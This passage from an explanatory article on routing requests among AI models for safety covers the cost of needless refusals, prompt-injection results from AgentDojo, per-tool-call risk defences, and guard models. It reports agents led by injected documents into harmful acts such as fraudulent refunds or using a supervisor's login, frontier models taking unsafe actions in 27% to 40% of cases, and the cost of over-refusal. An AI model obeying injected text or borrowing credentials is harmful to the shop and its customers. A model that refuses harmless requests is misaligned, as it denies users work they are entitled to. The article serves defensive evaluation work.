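Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how common dangerous requests are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. Model A does harm on 1% of the dangerous ones and refuses 16% of the harmless ones, while model B does harm on 2% and refuses 10%. Using A instead of B prevents 0.1 harms per 1,000 requests and adds about 59 needless refusals, or about 590 for each harm prevented. If each refusal costs the shop $3 in staff time, preventing one harm costs nearly $1,800. That may be worth paying to prevent a fraudulent $5,000 refund, but not a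 rude reply.

A better rule counts both errors. If a harm costs $H$, a needless refusal costs $R$, and $\hat r_m(x)$ is the estimated chance that model $m$ will needlessly refuse the request, the router should pick the model with the lowest

$$H\,\hat h_m(x) + R\,\hat r_m(x) .$$

This requires two good predictions for every model, when predicting harm alone was already difficult.

### Choosing a model before an agent starts work

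Agent tasks are harder to route by expected harm because the danger may not be visible in the request. A customer's refund request can be harmless, but a document the agent opens five steps later may contain a prompt injection. A router that chooses the model at the start can't account for that injection.

Bhatti and Vaddina used results from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against agents that use tools, to find out how much such a router could achieve. They calculated the harm rate for a perfect router, one that always picks, before the run starts, the model whose complete run would cause the least harm. Its harm rate was at most 1.05 percentage points lower than that of the best single model, or 1.8 points lower when they chose the single model using earlier data.

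This limit comes more from the models tested than from routing itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did harm in one of the 478 scenarios that every model completed (0.21%), and the next-safest model did harm in five. A router can hardly improve on a model that fails once, and if one model is the safest choice for every request, even excellent predictions won't change the decision. In a larger set of 949 scenarios, the predictions scored 0.88 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing, yet tuning produced a router that always picked the same model.

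Routing could help more with several models that have different weaknesses. When Bhatti and Vaddina removed the safest models, a router reduced harm by 2.9 points compared with a fixed model, but also lowered task success by 6.5 points. They don't count this as evidence for routing, since they chose which models to remove by looking at the same results. Their other attempt, on a different set of agent runs, had too little usable data. The 478 AgentDojo scenarios also cover only one family of prompt injections, so they don't establish whether routing helps more when the models' weaknesses differ.

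In one test, waiting until the agent had read the injected text raised the accuracy of harm predictions from 0.722 to 0.808. But when Bhatti and Vaddina held out whole families of injections as well as tasks, accuracy was 0.705 before the agent read the text and 0.703 after, so waiting didn't help with unfamiliar injections. They also found no published study of whether switching models during a run makes an attack less likely to succeed.

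Bhatti and Vaddina also tested a rule closer to ordinary cost-saving, which sends a task to a cheap model unless the predicted risk is high, and otherwise to a more expensive one. Thirteen versions did less harm than the fixed alternatives at the same planned budget and still completed at least 70% of tasks. In 12 of them, the cheap model was one its developer had trained to resist prompt injection. That model did no harm on its own in the scenarios used for this comparison, so the expensive model added nothing to safety. In the thirteenth, sending risky tasks to the expensive model cut harm from 5.9% to 0.3%. Hostile inputs can also influence routing, so a company needs to know how every model in the pool behaves, including those that normally get only easy work.

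### Defences around the agent

Bhatti and Vaddina argue that defences around the agent reduce harm more than the choice of model does. In AgentDojo's results for GPT-4o, the strongest defence reduced harm by 41 points, from 47.7% to 6.8%, compared with the two points available from perfect routing.

This comparison understates the value of choosing a good model. GPT-4o was a vulnerable starting point, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm rate was 0.21% without that defence. The two figures may not cover the same scenarios, but replacing GPT-4o with Claude for every task would probably have helped at least as much as the defence. The evidence therefore favours defences over choosing a model for each request, but not over choosing one safe model for every request.

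*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) separately tests a defence that scores the risk of each tool call, partly from the tool's name and the values the agent passes to it. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 57.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 96.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 39.8% |

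Every model with the defence did better than the best model without it. The defence also had little effect on ordinary work, as GPT-4o completed 79.5% of tasks with it and 80.0% without it when there was no attack. But these results come from the defence's developers, and an agent isn't safe enough to handle refunds if 40% of attacks on it still succeed.

How often an agent acts unsafely also depends on its options. *AURA-Eval* (2026) stops recorded agent runs just before a risky decision and asks a model for its next action. Frontier models chose an unsafe action in 27% to 40% of cases when there was no safe way to do what the user wanted, compared with 5% to 7% when there was one. This difference was larger than the one between frontier models in either situation. The shop might therefore prevent more harm by giving its agent a way to request a supervisor's approval than by searching for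 a model that never borrows a password. Because unsafe actions are so frequent here, a router could also reduce them by more than it could on AgentDojo, provided the models fail in different cases.

Telling an agent about a rule is less reliable than enforcing it. Bhatti and Vaddina examined four policies: asking the user to confirm, blocking network access, checking code before running it, and reviewing the plan a second time. No attack succeeded in the 130 runs under each policy, but only 10 of those runs had a comparable undefended run in which the attack could have succeeded, so the true success rate could be as high as 31%. The records also contain no sign that any software blocked an action. The agents may have read the policy and declined, which they might not do every time.

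Bhatti and Vaddina therefore recommend enforcing rules in the program that runs the agent's tools, outside the text the model reads. For example, the shop's program could reject any refund made with a login that doesn't belong to the agent. A prompt injection might lead the model to try the supervisor's password, but it couldn't change the rule, whichever model the router chose. Bhatti and Vaddina did not test this design.

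Some actions need more judgment than a fixed rule allows. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a small guard model that decides whether to execute each proposed action, ask the user or refuse. For the shop, it might allow a $40 refund for the torn jacket, ask about a $400 refund to a new card, and refuse to use another person's login. A company can make the guard more or less cautious by adjusting one threshold, without retraining it. Chen and colleagues warn that people who are interrupted too often learn to approve everything, even the most dangerous actions. The shop should therefore measure how often its guard asks about harmless refunds as well as how many harmful ones it stops.
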